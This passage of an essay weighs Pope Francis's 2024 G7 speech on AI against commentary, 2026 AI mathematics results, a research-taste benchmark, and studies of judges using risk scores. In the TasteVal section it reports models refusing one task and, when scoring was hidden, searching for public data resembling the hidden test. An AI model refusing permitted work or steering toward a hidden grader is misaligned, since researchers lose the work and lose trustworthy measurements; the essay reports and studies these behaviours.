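Winfield and Chan also noticed that Francis had not explicitly repeated the call for an international treaty on AI that he had made six months earlier. The other reports did not mention that he had previously asked governments to do more.

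### What commentators took the speech to mean

Brian Caulfield thought the speech was mainly about human nature. In *The AI Intervention*, an article for the anti-abortion journal Human Life Review, he admits he had hoped to hear Francis confront the leaders about abortion and euthanasia. He wondered at first whether AI was outside a pope's competence, but then reasoned that leaders with fixed views on abortion might still listen on a newer subject, and that Francis could use it to introduce Catholic thought about God, humanity and creation. He quotes the passage in which Francis sees "a loss, or at least an eclipse, of the sense of what is human". The sentence about people deciding "in their hearts" supports his reading equally well.

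Caulfield goes further than the text when he concludes that Francis made the case for "the preeminence of God". Francis describes God as the giver of human creativity and people as open to God. But his reasons for leaving decisions with people are practical judgment, hope and dignity, which a listener could accept without believing in God. Valases, writing for a George Washington University project on deepfakes and democracy, draws a similar lesson without the theology, taking Francis to mean that AI must stay focused on human beings so that it does not deprive them of dignity. Secular ethicists otherwise seem to have written little about the speech.

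The text best supports reading the speech as a call for governments to act, because Francis devotes the whole last part to politics. Quoting *Fratelli tutti*, he says many people find politics "a distasteful word" because politicians make mistakes, some are corrupt or inefficient, and other people try to discredit politics or replace it with economics. He asks whether the world can function without politics and answers, "No! Politics is necessary!" He also draws on *Laudato si'* to say that true statecraft means upholding high principles in difficult times and thinking of the long-term common good. He adds that piecemeal fixes cannot cure society's structural problems, and that the economy should be part of a wider political and social programme. He says good politics should direct human creativity along new channels without stifling it.

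Francis quotes passages he wrote in 2015 and 2020 about politics and the economy in general, and only then adds, "This is precisely the situation with artificial intelligence." The passages support the idea that governments should have authority over technology, but they do not specify what laws to pass. His closing line that "the onus is on politics" has the same limitation.

In early 2025, the Catholic scholars John Slattery of Duquesne University and Joseph Vukov of Loyola University Chicago wrote in the Catholic magazine America that Francis had given people a tradition and a language for their worries about AI. Their main criticism was that he had been relatively cautious. World leaders could easily agree with him, they argued, because everyone wants AI to do good and avoid harm. They wanted specific recommendations that would make leaders uncomfortable, and suggested subjects such as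 deepfakes, facial recognition and the energy that AI consumes.

They similarly complained that the Rome Call offered little enforcement. They noted that Microsoft was one of the first signatories and still dismissed its whole AI ethics and society team in March 2023.

Francis made one specific demand, the weapons ban, which Slattery and Vukov called "relatively uncontroversial". That may be true of public opinion, but it was not true of the governments in the room, whose communiqué avoided the word "ban". Slattery and Vukov made a stronger point when they argued that partly autonomous systems are the greater danger, because armed forces around the world already use them.

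For campaigners against autonomous weapons, the most important part of the speech is its call to ban them. Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign in 2013, quotes Francis's sentence that no machine should ever choose to take a human life in *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026), a comment on the first encyclical of his successor, Leo XIV. By May 2026 the organisation counted 130 states in favour of a binding agreement to prohibit or regulate these weapons. It attributes to both popes the argument that handing lethal decisions to algorithms shields politicians and commanders from the moral weight of their actions. Francis did not make that argument at the G7, though it would have given him a reason for the ban, and the address offers none.

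Benanti, Francis's adviser on AI, was more concerned with who owns the technology. A week after the summit, at a Vatican conference that Catholic News Service covered as a follow-up to the speech, he said that someone who buys a Tesla owns the car but only has a licence for the software that runs it, so the owner of the software can "define what is allowed and what is not allowed". With AI, he said, more and more processes move to the cloud, and whoever owns the cloud will own the processes. He also reported a concern at the United Nations that software developers could in effect colonise poorer countries.

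The address supports Benanti where Francis calls technology an "arrangement of power" that carries the worldview of its makers. In the Vatican's English text, Francis also writes that advanced microchips have already helped a few well-equipped nations to dominate the use of AI. Several of those nations were at the summit. But he names no company, and he describes major corporations as "key players" whose support the Rome Call can win. He was blunter on 22 June, when he asked for rules that limit "the monopoly of a few".

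People who fear that humanity could lose control of advanced AI might have drawn more on the speech than they did. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, responded within days. In the three-sentence *Future of Life Institute Statement on the Pope’s G7 AI Speech*, Tegmark (2024) "strongly supports" the pope's call for political action, which he says includes banning lethal autonomous weapons and keeping future AI systems under human control. He also urges the G7 to enact standards, but does not discuss whether machines can decide.

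Tegmark also doesn't mention the line that best suits his view, which says that advanced AI is not fully under the control of its users or programmers. Francis did not say this line aloud. He expects programs to improve by communicating with each other, and an AI that improves without its programmers is close to what many in this group fear. But he then makes a milder point, that complex tools shape the lives of the people who make them. A footnote refers to Marshall McLuhan and John Culkin, who wrote about how media change the people who use them. The passage is better evidence that Francis worried about unplanned effects than that he feared a machine takeover.

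Apart from Tegmark, neither people worried about losing control of AI nor the engineers who build it seem to have said much about the speech in 2024. Two years later, *Pope Leo's first AI encyclical* became a subject of debate on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss such risks.

### Where the readings lead to different policies

A person could hold several of these views at once, but they would lead to different policies. Suppose the mayor from the earlier example buys the program that ranks clinics for closure. Someone who thinks Francis was describing human nature would ask whether the mayor weighed the closure himself, and would not much care who wrote the software. Benanti would ask who owns it, since the owner could change the weights or withdraw the licence. A program written by the town would meet his concern, but the council could still close a clinic just because the program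 ranked it first. Someone who heard mainly a call for political action would want national rules for such programs, and would have to say whether the rules should require better data, public ownership or a human decision. The weapons campaigners would have no reason to object to the program.

They divide differently over military targeting. Under the ban, an army could keep a system that only proposes targets to an officer, but Slattery and Vukov would still want political limits on it. Someone most concerned with the human act of deciding would ask how long the officer had to examine each target and whether she ever refused one. Under the G7's paragraph, her government would have to show that its use of the system was responsible and lawful.

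The sharpest disagreement would be over an autonomous weapon that killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do. A government that understood the speech only as a request to manage the risks of AI could approve such a weapon, and might even think it had a duty to. Francis's sentence makes no exception for a machine that chooses well. In the LessWrong discussion of *Pope Leo's first AI encyclical*, one commenter considered a similar conflict between reducing suffering and keeping humans responsible for the use of force. The commenter expected the Church to insist on human responsibility, because it rarely gives up a principle for a better practical result.

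## The objection that machines do more than make technical choices

Francis never argued outright that a machine cannot decide. He came closest to giving reasons in his account of how AI works, which was in the part of the address he did not read aloud. An objector can therefore either say what deciding consists of and point to machines that do it, or show that his account of the technology is wrong. As of late 2026, the evidence is good for the second objection and more mixed for the first.

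### Deciding as something a system does

Many philosophers explain the mind by what it does. On this view, called functionalism, a belief is whatever inner state guides action in the way beliefs do, whether in neurons or in silicon. Daniel Dennett developed a practical version from 1971 onwards. Someone playing against a chess computer can't hope to predict its moves from its circuits, but can predict them quite well by assuming that it wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will pick a good move. Dennett held that anything people can reliably predict in this way has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters, and that a thermostat differs from a person only in degree. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), require an agent to represent how things are, to have motives about how they should be, and to act on both, which a company or a town council can do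 without having a heart.

No philosopher of this school seems to have answered Francis by name, but the case can be built from his own terms. He says that a decision demands a practical evaluation, which he links to phronesis. If that means weighing ends against each other, fitting the result to the particular case, and acting before all the facts are in, then an observer can check whether a machine does these things. A machine that does them makes decisions, and machines that don't yet may do so soon. The phrase "in their hearts" would then describe only what deciding is like for people, not what a decision is.

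Francis's account of an ethical decision in *An exciting and fearsome tool* (2024) also supports the objection, because it calls for attention to outcomes, values and duties. The ranking program could only subtract harm from savings, but the mayor who has to close a clinic could ask a current language model for a memo on the three possible closures and get one that covers the patients who would stop seeing a doctor, the promises the town has made, and what it owes to people who can't drive. If taking these things into account is enough, the memo comes close to what Francis describes.

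A defender will answer, correctly, that the model's makers gave it its ends. But people don't pick their first ends either; they get them from their parents and their bodies. And a civil servant who carries out a policy she voted against still makes decisions all day. Aquinas offers a better answer, that a person can find something lacking in any particular good and turn away from it. It is much less clear whether a machine can turn away from the goal its makers trained into it. Most of AI's achievements in 2026 don't test this, because people set the goal. In September, for example, OpenAI announced that AI had settled one of mathematics' million-dollar problems, about the equations for flowing fluids. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 autonomous agents did the work under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

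### The account of how AI works

Francis describes AI as "a logical chaining of algebraic operations" on categories of data. This is roughly what the hardware does. A language model multiplies and adds enormous tables of numbers and applies a few non-algebraic functions in between. But a description of the parts seldom shows what the whole can do. A brain is a chain of electrochemical events, and nobody concludes from this that people cannot govern. The word "categories" also fits some systems better than others. A program that predicts reoffending has fields for the type of offence and behaviour in prison, whereas a language model takes whatever text somebody gives it.

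Francis next claims that AI can examine only what someone has put in numerical terms. The clinic program had no column for the bus that will stop running in the spring, or for the nurse whom a group of refugees trust. But if a language model is given the minutes of the public meeting, and they include a patient's remark about the nurse, the software converts that remark into numbers along with the rest of the text. So the claim is true but rules out far less than Francis thought. The model still misses whatever nobody wrote down, such as the worries of the refugees who stayed away from the meeting. The mayor will miss those worries too if he stays in his office, but he can go to the clinic and ask about them.

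Francis also writes that AI "cannot propose general principles". His claim covers more than the software of 2024, because a few lines later he appeals to "the inherent limitations of computation itself". In context, he is warning people not to treat a calculation about some prisoners as a truth about human beings. That warning is sound, but the claim is false if taken literally. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of the results are full solutions and that only 78 of the 372 are counterexamples. Most of the others prove or disprove general statements. Mathematicians had proposed those statements, but a long proof normally depends on further general statements that its writer has to come up with.

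Francis adds that people can surprise us and that a machine cannot take this into account. A machine can do so in one sense: if a program puts a prisoner's risk of reoffending at 30%, its estimate allows for the seven in ten similar prisoners who will not reoffend. But the program cannot account for a change in this particular man that is not reflected in its data. A judge who meets him may notice such a change, though she may also be mistaken.

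Other parts of the account still hold. The quality of a system's answers still depends on its data and on how people have structured that data. Programmers still struggle to explain how a system reaches its results. Francis's successor, Leo XIV, went further on this point in paragraph 98 of his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), writing that modern AI systems are "more 'cultivated' than 'built'" and that much about their inner workings remains unknown. Commonweal compares the developer to a farmer, who prepares the soil but does not manufacture the fruit. It reads the passage as increasing developers' responsibility, because they can predict less about how their systems will turn out.

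Leo's description is accurate, and it weakens Francis's argument from algebra. If nobody knows how a system arrives at its outputs, nobody can use its mechanism to show that it doesn't evaluate anything. For the same reason, the objector can't infer from a thoughtful memo that the system weighed the clinics.

### "Reinforcing" and the mathematics of 2026

Francis's boldest technical claim is that generative AI is "reinforcing". He writes that it "does not develop new analyses or concepts" and that the more often it finds an idea, the more valid it treats that idea as being. A fair test of this claim would use a false idea that experts had repeated for decades.

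The Exponential Time Hypothesis was such an idea. It concerns a standard problem in computer science, which is to decide whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. The hypothesis was that, in the worst case, the time any method needs grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hundreds of papers, in fields from databases to computational biology, took it as a premise. By Francis's account, a model trained on that literature should have helped to entrench it. On 16 October 2026 OpenAI's system disproved it. By the next day the disproof had been written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Yang's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (2026), an account in Chinese, adds that two of the three people who first proposed the hypothesis, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, are helping to lead the effort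 to study and explain the result.

OpenAI announced the disproof on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, together with a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that when waves focus very sharply, they do so only for a moment, so that at a typical time the focusing is much weaker than in the worst case. Human mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019, and OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension. Other famous conjectures follow from it, including the Kakeya conjecture, which grew out of a question about how little room one needs to turn a needle around. According to Yang, the key to the proof is a newly constructed auxiliary equation, which seems a clear example of "new analyses or concepts".

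One could reply that such systems only recombine what they have read. An earlier result gives this some support. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI said the model was a general-purpose one that had not been trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. It used existing tools that had not been applied to this problem before. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematical work, says that the model invented nothing "fundamentally new" and "just executed like an amazing mathematician".

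But most good human mathematics is like that too, and Francis denied machines much more than the highest kind of originality. The same article quotes Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, who thinks people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true, in which case the experts were the ones reinforcing a received idea.

The claim is still partly right as a warning about everyday use. Francis was thinking of students, and a student who asks a chatbot for an essay on the causes of the First World War will mostly get the usual causes. If a million students do the same, those causes will come to look like the only ones. We can't learn from a theorem about waves whether that is happening. Francis's mistake was to present a likely effect of how people use the tool as a limit on what it can do.

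### Choosing experiments

Mathematics can make machines look more capable than they are in one respect, because a proof checker can verify an attempt without anyone exercising judgment. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, made this point the day after the October release. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), he wrote that the new system might be a real step towards general intelligence, or it might be clever engineering "in a verifiable domain with no generality whatsoever". Aquinas counted even syllogisms as art, so he would also have looked for prudence outside mathematics.

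Scientific research is closer to what he had in mind. A scientist with a limited budget has to choose her next experiment without knowing how it will turn out, interpret ambiguous results, and sometimes give up an idea she likes. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure this skill separately from programming ability. They created eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model, and kept the details secret so that solutions could not leak.

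Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two roles. A "Researcher" describes an experiment in words, and a "Coder", which is the same AI model in every run, writes the program, runs it and reports the results. The Researcher then proposes the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a chip made for AI work, or until 120 hours have passed. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 AI models as the Researcher. They also recruited 24 human experts for the role, at least two for each task, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts had the same Coder and budgets, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task became the standard.

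The main measure is a ratio of computing times. If the best expert needs 40 hours to reach a certain score and the model needs 20, the ratio is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, made by the AI company Anthropic, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results varied enormously from task to task, so the model was not necessarily more than twice as efficient on every task. Each run cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

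This is good evidence that a machine can act well under uncertainty and adapt to what it finds. The models even coped, to some extent, without being told how success would be measured, which a mayor is never told. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and said only that a score existed. Two earlier Opus models then built their own tests of progress in almost every run, and the better of the two often looked for public data similar to what it guessed the hidden test would contain. Their efficiency fell to 49% and 40% of its former level, though with only four tasks the drop could be chance.

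The experts were still better at judging how much a result meant. The strongest of them first measured how much scores varied between repeated runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. This weakness matters because knowing how far to trust one's own evidence is part of practical wisdom as well as of science.

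Francis might also have taken comfort from the models' submissions. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 of them by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. Most of the better ones combined published methods. But the human experts' submissions contained no inventions either, and 72% of them were also combinations. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for either people or models to produce new ideas.

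The design leaves out the weighing of ends. Every run had one goal, the highest score, and Jaffe and Sherburn say they did not measure the ability to pick problems worth solving. In Aristotle's terms, Opus 5.5 deliberated about means better than the experts did.

Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to do one of the eight tasks, which comes closer to a choice of ends. Jaffe and Sherburn recorded the refusals as missing data, which is sensible in a benchmark. But if one of the 24 experts had read the task and declined it, everyone would say that she had decided not to take part, and the objector will say the same of the models. A defender of Francis will say that Anthropic made the decision when it trained its models to turn down certain requests, and that the models merely applied its criteria. The recorded facts about the refusals are compatible with both views.

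### The reply from answerability

A defender of Francis can therefore accept the mathematics and the experiments and reply that they don't affect his distinction between choosing and deciding, which depends on who does it. A person who decides has a conscience, has to answer to others, and has a life of her own that can go well or badly. On this view, a machine has none of these, so its choices stay technical however good they get.

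An easily missed citation in the address provides a basis for this. Shortly before he compares AI with a knife, Francis cites paragraph 16 of *Gaudium et spes*, a 1965 document of the Second Vatican Council. That paragraph, which is about conscience, says that people have in their hearts a law written by God, that their dignity lies in obeying it, and that God will judge them by it. Francis does not cite it again when he says that people decide "in their hearts", so the connection is an inference, but it gives the phrase much more meaning than reading it as "deep down" would.

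Some parts of the reply are stronger than others. The philosopher John Haugeland gave a secular version of the idea of a life at stake when he wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". The mayor can lose the next election, and he may lie awake over the Harbour clinic. But we do not generally want people to have a personal stake in what they decide. A judge whose brother is on trial has to step aside. The point must be that the judge knows from her own life what losing years of it would mean, even though the sentence takes nothing from her. That is plausible, but it makes the requirement harder to check, because a judge can know this and go all day without thinking about it.

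Answerability is more solid, because it partly consists of things people can see. Those affected can ask the mayor for his reasons, argue with them and vote him out. Mathematics can do without much of this. Henry Yuen, a specialist in quantum computing, read an AI-written proof in his own field and found the crucial step deep in the paper, "without any fuss or fanfare". In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he says that the Lean check gives him no understanding. That is annoying for him, but the theorem is still true. Closing a clinic is different, because nobody can check that decision the way one checks a proof, and the patients are owed a reason they can dispute.

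The objector can answer that a model also gives reasons, often better ones than the mayor's. But nobody can yet tell whether those reasons are what produced the output, and here the ignorance Leo describes does count against the machine. People also invent reasons after the fact, but a mayor who has done so can be ashamed when someone catches him, and he can resign. A town might instead make the supplier pay for mistakes, which would be useful, but then the supplier's directors would be answering for them, not the program. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias warned of a "responsibility gap" around learning machines, whose makers cannot foresee what they will do and so cannot fairly take the blame. Commonweal's reading of Leo closes part of that gap, because a company that releases something it cannot predict can at least answer for having released it.

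This reply mostly replaces Francis's argument rather than rescuing it. He wrote that human beings are *capable* of deciding and implied that machines are not, and he supported this claim about abilities with claims about what algorithms can and cannot do. The reply instead holds, in effect, that an act counts as a decision only if somebody answers for it, from which it follows almost by definition that today's machines do not decide. No benchmark result could then overturn the distinction, but we also learn nothing new about machines from it.

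The word "almost" leaves room for a test, and a defender ought to say what would count. There would be a serious case for treating a system as answerable if researchers could show that its stated reasons were the ones it acted on, that it kept commitments when breaking them would have benefited it, and that it could suffer a loss that mattered to it. Researchers could study the first two with better tools. The third depends on whether anything matters to a machine at all, and there is no agreed way to find that out, or to find out whether a machine has a conscience. A defender who says that no result could show a conscience in a machine may be right, but he is then stating a conviction about persons, and the objector has no more reason to share it than he has to share hers.

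He could also argue, as Weizenbaum did, that people ought to keep certain acts for themselves whatever machines turn out to be. Because this is a rule for human institutions, different evidence would count against it, namely evidence that people are worse off for following it.

### Which claims the demand needs

Francis left the technical account out when he spoke and still made his demand, so the demand doesn't depend on that account. It is unaffected by the discovery that AI can produce new analyses and general statements, or by the fact that being limited to numbers is hardly a limit once numbers can represent a town's minutes and letters. But these findings do undermine the contrast between choosing and deciding as he drew it in the full text. Calling machines' choices *merely* technical can no longer mean that machines follow set criteria or repeat what they find.

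Francis's demand depends on the premise that some matters require a person who will answer for them, but he concludes more broadly that decision-making must *always* be left to the human person. In the TasteVal runs, a model spent hours choosing which experiment came next, and it is hard to name anyone it wronged. Nobody was waiting for an explanation, and the people who had set the goal could check the score. If the reason for the rule is that someone must answer for the decision, the rule covers closing clinics and sentencing prisoners, but it leaves much laboratory work to whoever or whatever does it best. Tulloch's version for the Vatican's news service, which limited the rule to "important decisions", is closer to what the argument supports, provided that "important" means important to someone who could fairly ask for a reason.

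Francis also feared that people would come to depend on the choices of machines, and none of the results of 2026 weaken this part of his argument. The mathematicians are now an early case. OpenAI calls its manuscripts "raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to turn them into understanding. Impagliazzo, Paturi and their colleague Ryan Williams said in an open letter, quoted in Zhang's *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (2026), that other people must be able to reconstruct such a result, question it and build on it. They ask for this even though a computer has already checked the proof in Lean.

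## Whether a human decision protects the person being judged

The only case of dependence on machines that Francis describes in any detail is the program that helps judges decide whether to grant home confinement. The judge still makes the decision, but Francis does not address how much this helps the prisoner. Most of the evidence on that question comes from American courts. It gives little support to the people who promoted such programs, and not much more to those who trust judges to correct the programs' mistakes.

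### Four complaints and two reasons

In the Vatican's full text, the program predicts how likely a prisoner is to commit the same crime again. Francis worries that the program may in practice make the decision, and he says that the categories of data it uses, such as ethnic origin, education and credit rating, can contain prejudice. He objects that a minor offence from years ago, such as an unpaid parking fine, will count against the prisoner. He also says that people can surprise us, which recalls his remarks to the Minerva Dialogues.

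These complaints mix two reasons for wanting a judge to decide. The first is that the prisoner, or the public, may get a better result. The complaints about prejudice and old parking fines are mainly of this kind, because a fairer and more accurate program would answer them. The second reason is respect. A court deciding on someone's freedom owes him a person who will listen, explain the decision and perhaps show mercy, even if the program would have reached the same answer. The worry about machines making the final decision is of this second kind, because letting a machine decide can wrong a prisoner even when it predicts his behaviour correctly. Francis gives the second reason some support when he says that an ethical decision takes account of duties as well as outcomes.

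The complaint about surprise can concern both the quality of the result and what the person being judged deserves. A judge who notices a change that the program missed may reach a better result. She may also think that a man deserves the chance to surprise her, even if she sees no particular sign that he will.

### What goes into a score

Most risk-assessment tools are much simpler than Francis's account of AI suggests. Dozens of American jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when deciding whether to release an arrested person before trial. As Imai, Shin and colleagues explain in *Triage Score* (2026), the PSA uses the person's age and eight items of criminal history. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new offence, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A local formula then converts the scores into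 a recommendation, and the whole calculation can be done by hand.

Like the PSA, most such tools still use old statistical methods with fixed weights, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research on them. The review identified only one real use of modern machine learning, by Pennsylvania's parole board.

Francis's list of inputs fits these tools badly. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the tools do not use race to predict crime. The review lists age, criminal history, pending charges, employment and vocational background as typical inputs, but not credit ratings. The Level of Service Inventory, which courts and probation services use in many countries, is closer to his list because it also covers schooling and money troubles.

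Leaving race out of the inputs does not stop scores from differing by race, however. Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white ones, so a tool that counts youth as a risk factor will raise their scores more often. A deeper problem is that researchers want to predict crime but usually have to settle for predicting arrests or convictions, which depend partly on where the police look. Francis was probably wrong about how prejudice enters these tools, but he was right that it can enter through the data.

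The parking fine in his example is also an unlikely input, since the PSA and similar tools count charges, convictions and missed court dates. His general complaint is stronger than the example, because eight of the PSA's nine inputs concern a person's criminal record and the ninth is age. A man who has given up drinking and found steady work can therefore improve his score only by letting time pass.

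Researchers often measure a tool's accuracy by how often it gives a higher score to a person who went on to offend than to one who did not. Guessing would be right half the time, a result of 0.5, and a perfect tool would reach 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a range of 0.64 to 0.73 for six tools that courts use before trial. For sentencing tools, results in the larger studies ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. These tools do better than guessing but can still make many mistakes.

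### A thousand prisoners

Suppose 1,000 prisoners apply for home confinement, and 200 of them would reoffend if they got it. The tool classifies 70% of each group correctly, which gives it a score of 0.70 on the scale above. It flags 140 of the 200 who would reoffend and misses 60. It also wrongly flags 30% of the other 800, or 240 people. Of the 380 people it flags, 63% would not have reoffended.

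The outcome depends on the judge. She might follow every flag. She might, for no good reason, release a tenth of the flagged prisoners, or reverse a tenth of all the recommendations, which would also keep in prison some people the tool had cleared. Or she might release a tenth of the flagged prisoners, 38 people, because she knows their cases well, and be right about 34 of them.

| What the judge does | Kept in prison | Of these, would not have reoffended | Sent home | Of these, reoffend |
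|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every flag | 380 | 240 | 620 | 60 |
| Releases a tenth of the flagged at random | 342 | 216 | 658 | 74 |
| Reverses a tenth of all recommendations at random | 404 | 272 | 596 | 68 |
| Releases a tenth of the flagged with good knowledge | 342 | 206 | 658 | 64 |

The judge who reverses recommendations at random in both directions makes things worse for both prisoners and the public. She keeps 32 more harmless people in prison than the tool would have, and eight more people reoffend. A judge who randomly reverses only recommendations against release does better, because most of the flagged prisoners were harmless. She frees 24 harmless prisoners, but 14 more people reoffend. A court that wanted to be more lenient could do better by raising the score at which the tool flags someone, since that would free the flagged prisoners with the lowest risk scores.

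Good knowledge helps a lot when the judge uses it. She frees 34 harmless people, and only four of those she releases reoffend. But she overrides so few flags that 206 harmless people stay in prison. Requiring a human decision protects a prisoner only if the judge knows something useful about him and is willing to act on it.

The totals cannot show which policy is best. Sending everybody home would produce only 200 mistakes, fewer than for any judge in the table, but every mistake would be a prisoner who reoffends. Somebody has to decide how many needless prison terms are worth accepting to prevent one crime. This is the same sort of decision as the mayor's choice of weights for money and missed care, and data about past prisoners cannot settle it.

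The example can also show how a tool that never sees a prisoner's race may still treat two groups differently. Suppose the 1,000 prisoners come from two groups of 500, and that 150 people in the first and 50 in the second would reoffend. The tool is fair in one sense, because in each group it is right about 70% of reoffenders and 70% of the rest. In the first group it flags 210 people, half of them correctly. In the second it flags 170, but only 35 of them, about a fifth, correctly. A flagged prisoner from the second group could reasonably complain that his flag is much less likely to be correct. Adjusting the tool to make flags equally reliable in both groups would make its error rates differ instead. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that no tool can satisfy both ideas of fairness except in unusual circumstances, such as equal rates of reoffending. A judge who takes over the decision faces the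 same conflict, though she can at least say which idea of fairness she followed.

### Judges with and without a score

Researchers struggle to find out which judges resemble which row of the table, because when a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody learns what that person would have done at home. They can show judges the score in some cases, picked at random, and compare the results. They can also compare strict and lenient judges who receive similar cases. Most of these studies concern bail, the conditions on which an arrested person may go home before trial. Francis's example is slightly different because his prisoners have already been convicted.

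In the newest trial, Imai and colleagues studied 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Judges saw the PSA in a randomly chosen subset of these cases. They released 18.3% of people without cash bail when they didn't see it and 23.6% when they did, a difference too large to put down to luck. The PSA recommended releasing about two-thirds. Judges demanded cash bail from someone the PSA recommended releasing in 52.7% of all cases where they didn't see the recommendation, and in 46.1% of all cases where they did.

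The judges may have seen a real risk in some of these people. Of those given cash bail against the tool's advice, which the judges had not seen, 14.0% were later arrested or cited for a new offence, compared with 9.8% of those whom both the judge and the tool would have released. Imai and colleagues warn against reading much into these raw rates, because they don't show what the first group would have done without bail. Even with bail set, 86% of that group had no new offence on record.

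The same researchers identify a fault in risk scores that more accurate prediction would not fix. A score estimates what a person will do if the judge does not intervene, so a high score looks like a reason to intervene. But some people will offend whatever the judge does, and intervening will make others more likely to offend, perhaps because they lose their jobs while in jail. To decide well about home confinement, a judge would have to consider how prison will affect the prisoner as well as what he might do at home. That is much closer to Francis's "practical evaluation" than anything the PSA does.

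Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared cases before and after a large Texas county adopted risk assessment overnight. Release without a money payment rose by 6.5% and detention before trial fell by 8.5%. Both effects disappeared within two months, so a study of a tool's first weeks may not show its lasting effects.

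*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) presents the most awkward findings for defenders of human discretion. It examines bail judges in an American city who could override an algorithm's recommendation. For 90% of the judges, the overrides were less accurate than the algorithm would have been. Most of these judges did about as well as if they had overridden it at random, so the random rows of the table describe them fairly well.

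Angelova and colleagues also report that the other 10% did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, in both accuracy and fairness. So judges with good knowledge of the case exist, but they are rare. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, these judges seemed to differ from the rest in being less likely to release people who faced violent charges or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave. The study included only 62 judges, so this explanation is less certain than the main result, but it suggests that seeing more of a case helps only those who can tell which facts are important.

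An earlier trial of the PSA, in Dane County, Wisconsin, was more favourable to judges. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. Judges who had not seen the tool's recommendation agreed with it in 69.9% of cases, compared with 75.5% for those who had. Seeing it did not make their decisions measurably more accurate. But following the tool alone would have meant requiring cash bail unnecessarily from more people, especially arrestees who were not white. The researchers also tested a large language model in the judge's place, and it did worse than the judge, though that result is dated because language models have improved a great deal since then.

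Whether the Dane County judges were better than the tool depends on how bad one thinks a needless demand for bail is. If the aim is to prevent missed court dates, the judges are the better choice for anyone who thinks a needless demand is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. If the aim is to prevent violent crime, they are the better choice even for someone who thinks a needless demand is only about a third as bad as a violent offence.

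Dane County and Utah used the same scores but different formulas for turning them into advice. In the Dane County cases where judges did not see the tool's advice, it recommended cash bail 36.5% of the time and the judges demanded it 25.2% of the time, so human decisions protected people from the tool's harsher recommendations. In Utah, people would have been released far more often if the tool's advice had been followed. Francis's rule does not consider who the judge is, though that could easily matter most to someone under arrest.

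Virginia's experience is closer to Francis's example because it concerns people who had been convicted. The state introduced a tool to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could keep out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response, but it found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. People with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones, so the changes roughly cancelled out, according to an abstract of a talk by Stevenson in Harvard School of Public Health's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021). According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, simulations suggest that judges who always followed the tool would have sent fewer people to prison, with slightly more reoffending.

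Much of the hope for such tools comes from a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. They trained an algorithm on past bail cases and simulated the results if it had made the decisions. It could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without more crime. Judges had released people with a 75% risk at nearly the same rate as people with a 48% risk. They gave too much weight to the current charge, treating dangerous people as safe if the latest offence was minor. A model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, because it learned their usual habits without their inconsistency from one case to the next.

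Real courts have not achieved gains that large. Their tools are cruder than Kleinberg's algorithm, and judges often ignore them. Together, the field studies show that keeping a human judge does not reliably produce better results for the people she judges, and that adding a score changes the results less than either enthusiasts or critics expected.

### Whether the machine gets the last word

Francis's worry that machines will have the last word looks exaggerated as a general description of these courts. Courts overruled the PSA in a quarter of cases in Dane County and in half in Utah. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign in the research that judges rely too heavily on the tools, and in Virginia the tool's influence shrank over time.

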